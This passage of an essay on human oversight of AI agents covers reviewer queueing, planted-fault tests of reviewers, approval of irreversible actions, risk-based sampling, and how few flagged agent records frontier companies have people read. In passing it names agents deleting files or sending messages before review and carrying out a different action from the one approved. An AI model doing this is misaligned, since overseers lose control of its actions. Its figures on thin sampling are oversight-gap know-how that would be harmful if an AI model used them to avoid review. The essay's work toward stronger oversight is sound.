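This is the earlier formula for landings with one new term, V, the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. As before, u is the share of capacity in use. A 10-minute review takes about 14 minutes by the clock if the reviewer spreads the 42 minutes evenly over the hour. At three quarters of capacity, the average wait is 21 minutes if every review takes 10 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take 4 minutes and the tenth takes 64, the average review still takes 10 minutes, but the average wait is 91 minutes.

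A good reply is to limit the reviewers' time instead of the number of tasks. In Naito's example, an institution caps its examiners' review time at 100 hours a week and carries unfinished work over to the next week. If reviews take longer than estimated, the queue grows, but no one has to work faster. Controllers can't postpone work this way, because aircraft already in the sector need immediate attention. Since reviewers can, they may need less spare capacity than the Maastricht sectors, which run about half full because traffic arrives in bunches.

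Rough estimates would still help with scheduling. Naito proposes scoring each submission by features that software can count. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual number of pages scores 6. For code, the size of a change and how widely it is spread might work, since both are linked to review effort. But nobody has tested the score against review times, and people would learn to keep the counted features low.

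### Hurried reviewers look productive

A company that sets its limit from timed reviews can overestimate its capacity. Suppose reviewers under pressure begin to skim, and the average review falls from 10 minutes to 5. The measured capacity doubles to 8.4 tasks an hour, so the company doubles the number of agents, and the pressure gets worse. Managers who want more output have little reason to question the new figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agent developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

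Patent examination provides evidence of this risk. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions cut the hours allowed for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Their capacity would have seemed to rise if it had been measured by applications processed.

The remedy is to measure what reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known faults in the work and comparing the share that reviewers find at their normal load with the share they find when they have plenty of time. To tell reliably whether reviewers catch 80 per cent of faults or only 60, a company needs about 80 planted faults at each workload. A reviewer who checks 25 tasks a day, one in twenty of which contains a planted fault, would need more than three months to reach 80. Ten reviewers together would need less than two weeks, so the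 method suits large teams better than small ones.

### Actions that come before the review

A limit on finished work doesn't control what an agent does while it is working. The agent may delete files or send a message before anyone reads its report. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some actions may be impossible to roll back. Requiring approval in advance doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may carry out a different action from the one a person approved.

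A company can keep agents in a sandbox and require approval for the few irreversible actions. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools and roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect.

The reviewer has to handle these approvals within the same 42 minutes. If each agent asks six times an hour and each request takes a minute to consider, two agents use 12 minutes, leaving time for 3 reviews instead of 4.2. Eight agents on two-hour tasks would need 48 minutes for approvals alone, which is more than the reviewer has. One person can supervise many long-running agents only if the agents rarely need approval.

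### Reading by risk and reading a sample

Critics also object that if a person has to read everything, all the work can go only as fast as that person reads. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) makes this point and recommends matching the review to the risk. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review those that are, for example, irreversible or new.

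Suppose 60 per cent of tasks are low-risk, 30 per cent are ordinary and 10 per cent are high-risk. High-risk tasks take 40 minutes to review and the others take 10. If a reviewer reads everything, the average is 13 minutes a task, so 42 minutes of review per hour covers 3.2 tasks. If the reviewer reads only one low-risk task in ten, the average falls to 7.6 minutes and the rate rises to 5.5 tasks an hour. Skipping low-risk tasks entirely would raise it only to 6. High-risk tasks now take up more than half of the review time, so further gains depend mainly on making those reviews shorter.

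Sampling shows how often a category of work goes wrong, but it doesn't catch most of the faults. If the reviewer reads one low-risk task in ten, nine faults in ten get through. Sampling is also a slow way to confirm that a category is safe. A company needs about 300 faultless checks before it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of tasks are faulty, and at these rates one reviewer would take about 150 working days to do them.

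AI companies already sample a much smaller share than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of them. If 1 per cent of the flagged records contained something serious, that would be 1,000 a week, and a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. AI agents often screen the records first, so the 50 are probably better chosen than a random sample, but the result then depends on how well the agents choose.

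### Rivals that don't wait

Airlines accept ground delays partly because the Command Center delays their competitors too. A company that limits its own agents cannot count on its competitors doing the same. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should drop human review because it gives no real assurance and will hold back every firm that keeps it. Its claim that agents review at least as well as people is stronger than the mixed evidence on automated reviewers supports. *Beyond Code Generation* also asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

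The competitive pressure is real even if that argument is wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. The loss from waiting for review may be smaller than it looks, since Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose far less than the amount of code. But a firm that reviews carefully is slowed immediately, while faults in a rival's work may not show for months.

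Regulators could require every firm to wait for its reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but Naito points out that such rules don't address how reviewers are to keep up as the volume grows. A declared capacity would address this if regulators also checked how many planted faults reviewers caught. Otherwise, firms would have the same reason as European air traffic providers to declare a high figure.

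A limit is easier to impose where one organisation controls access, as GitHub and arXiv do, but even then it may not last. In 2007 the United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule that limited applicants to 25 claims per application as of right, then withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.
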